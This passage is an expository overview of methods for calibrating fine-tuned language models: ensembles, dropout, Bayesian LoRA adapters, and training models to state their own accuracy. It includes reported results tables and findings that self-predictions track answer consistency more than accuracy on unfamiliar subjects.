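A small training set doesn't fully determine what a model should predict on new questions, so models from different training runs may fit the same examples equally well but disagree elsewhere. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several models, which lowers confidence where they disagree. If three models give an answer probabilities of 99%, 97% and 10%, the average is 69%. Averaging doesn't help when all the models agree on a wrong answer.

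Wang and colleagues tested an ensemble of three fine-tuned models. They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off a small part of a single network and averages the results of several tries. The table compares these with the other methods they applied to Llama 3 8B. All the models trained on OpenBookQA, so the psychology questions show how well each method works on another subject:

| Method | Accuracy on OpenBookQA | ECE on OpenBookQA | ECE on MMLU psychology |
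|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 84.8% | 0.112 | 0.234 |
| Temperature scaling | 84.8% | 0.099 | 0.213 |
| Dropout, average of four | 83.6% | 0.091 | 0.204 |
| Ensemble of three models | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.188 |
| CogCalib with label smoothing | 85.6% | 0.025 | 0.148 |
| CogCalib with the entropy penalty | 86.2% | 0.073 | 0.095 |

The ensemble was the most accurate and almost halved the ECE on OpenBookQA. But it takes three times as much training, and every answer requires running three models. CogCalib with label smoothing was better calibrated and requires running only one model. Every method left substantial error on psychology.

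Bayesian adapters let us average the predictions of many models with less compute than training each model separately. LoRA represents the change fine-tuning makes to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables, B and A. A Bayesian version learns a mean and a spread for each number in A instead of a single value. To answer a question, it draws several versions of A at random, runs the model with each and averages the probabilities. A penalty during training keeps the learned distributions close to a fixed starting distribution, so they don't collapse onto a single confident solution.

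Rahmati and colleagues place a much smaller table, E, between B and A, and make only E random. If A has eight rows of 4,096 numbers, that part of the network then has 64 random values instead of 32,768. They also add a small network that sets the distribution of E for each question, so that the model can be less certain when the question itself is ambiguous.

In one study that fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on six sets of commonsense questions, a new Bayesian adapter was better calibrated than ensembles, dropout and earlier Bayesian adapters. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the new adapter trained for 1,500 steps on most tasks and the others for 5,000, and shorter training may itself limit overconfidence. This is less of a concern because each model's stopping point was chosen on held-out data. The new adapter's calibrated results average ten random draws, so each answer needs ten runs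 instead of one.

### Training a model to state its own accuracy

Fine-tuning can also teach calibration directly if the training target is the model's chance of being right. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B this way.

One study sampled ten answers to each training question and counted how many matched the most common one. It then checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right. For instance, if answers that appeared nine times out of ten were right 60% of the time, the training target would be the most common answer with a stated confidence of about 60%. The study added a little random noise to the percentages so that the model would use more than a few round figures.

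The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini after it trained on the first three datasets together. The test questions from those datasets were new, and the model had no training on the last three datasets:

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
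| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Calibration went from very poor to good on the datasets the model had trained on. Accuracy barely changed, because the training answers were the model's own, so the improvement came from changes in its confidence. The gains look especially large because calibration started out so poor. Overconfidence can produce an ECE of 0.75 only if accuracy is 25% or less, so GPT-4.1-mini was probably solving the maths problems without its usual written working.

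The gains were smaller on the other datasets. Calibration improved on medicine and law but got worse on TruthfulQA. The ranking of right and wrong answers improved on all three.

Converting agreement among the model's samples into accuracy was essential. When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to state the level of agreement instead, its expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU-Pro was 0.31, compared with 0.05 with the conversion. The samples often agreed on wrong answers, so the model learned to be overconfident.

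Learning to state its confidence as a percentage didn't teach the model to judge which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on these comparisons didn't reliably improve its percentages either. Training on both tasks together worked better, lowering ECE to 0.15 on both medicine and law. On TruthfulQA, ECE was 0.13, still above the original 0.10. For Llama 3.1 70B, joint training also improved the percentages, but it made the comparisons worse than training on comparisons alone.

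Creating training data by sampling ten answers per question takes a lot of computation, although the finished model needs to answer only once. *ConfTuner* avoids this sampling by using the Brier score as a loss for the stated percentage, which requires only a label for whether each answer was right. Because the Brier score is a proper loss, the expected loss is lowest when the stated percentage matches the probability that the answer is right, so the training data doesn't need to include target percentages. The method improved calibration on a range of reasoning tasks, and the better-calibrated confidence helped models correct their own mistakes and decide when to pass a question to a stronger model.

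### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

A model might predict its accuracy by identifying the kinds of question it tends to get right, or from how strongly it favours one answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to separate the two. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would put on the right option. They compared the predictions with the actual probability and with consistency, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong.

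Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number and the trained ones gave their prediction through an added output.

The predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy when the test questions were close to the training data, and more strongly with consistency when they were less similar. When Qwen3.5 9B was trained on arithmetic and tested on similar arithmetic, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. In the medical test, it often predicted high accuracy on questions where it consistently chose a wrong answer.

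Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training and could then do so on other subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training questions. Yax and colleagues argue that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so nothing inside it distinguishes the two. It can learn from experience that it is bad at a certain kind of question, but this helps little with other kinds.

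The tests used models with no written reasoning and no more than about 14 billion parameters, so larger models or ones that check their work may do better. The adapters trained to predict accuracy also leave the model unable to answer questions, so a developer has to switch them off to get an answer.

Overconfidence from fine-tuning is a difficult case for confidence estimates based on how consistently a model gives the same answer. Supervised fine-tuning can make a model repeat one answer more often without making that answer more likely to be right. On unfamiliar subjects, the estimate would then rise along with the model's overconfidence.
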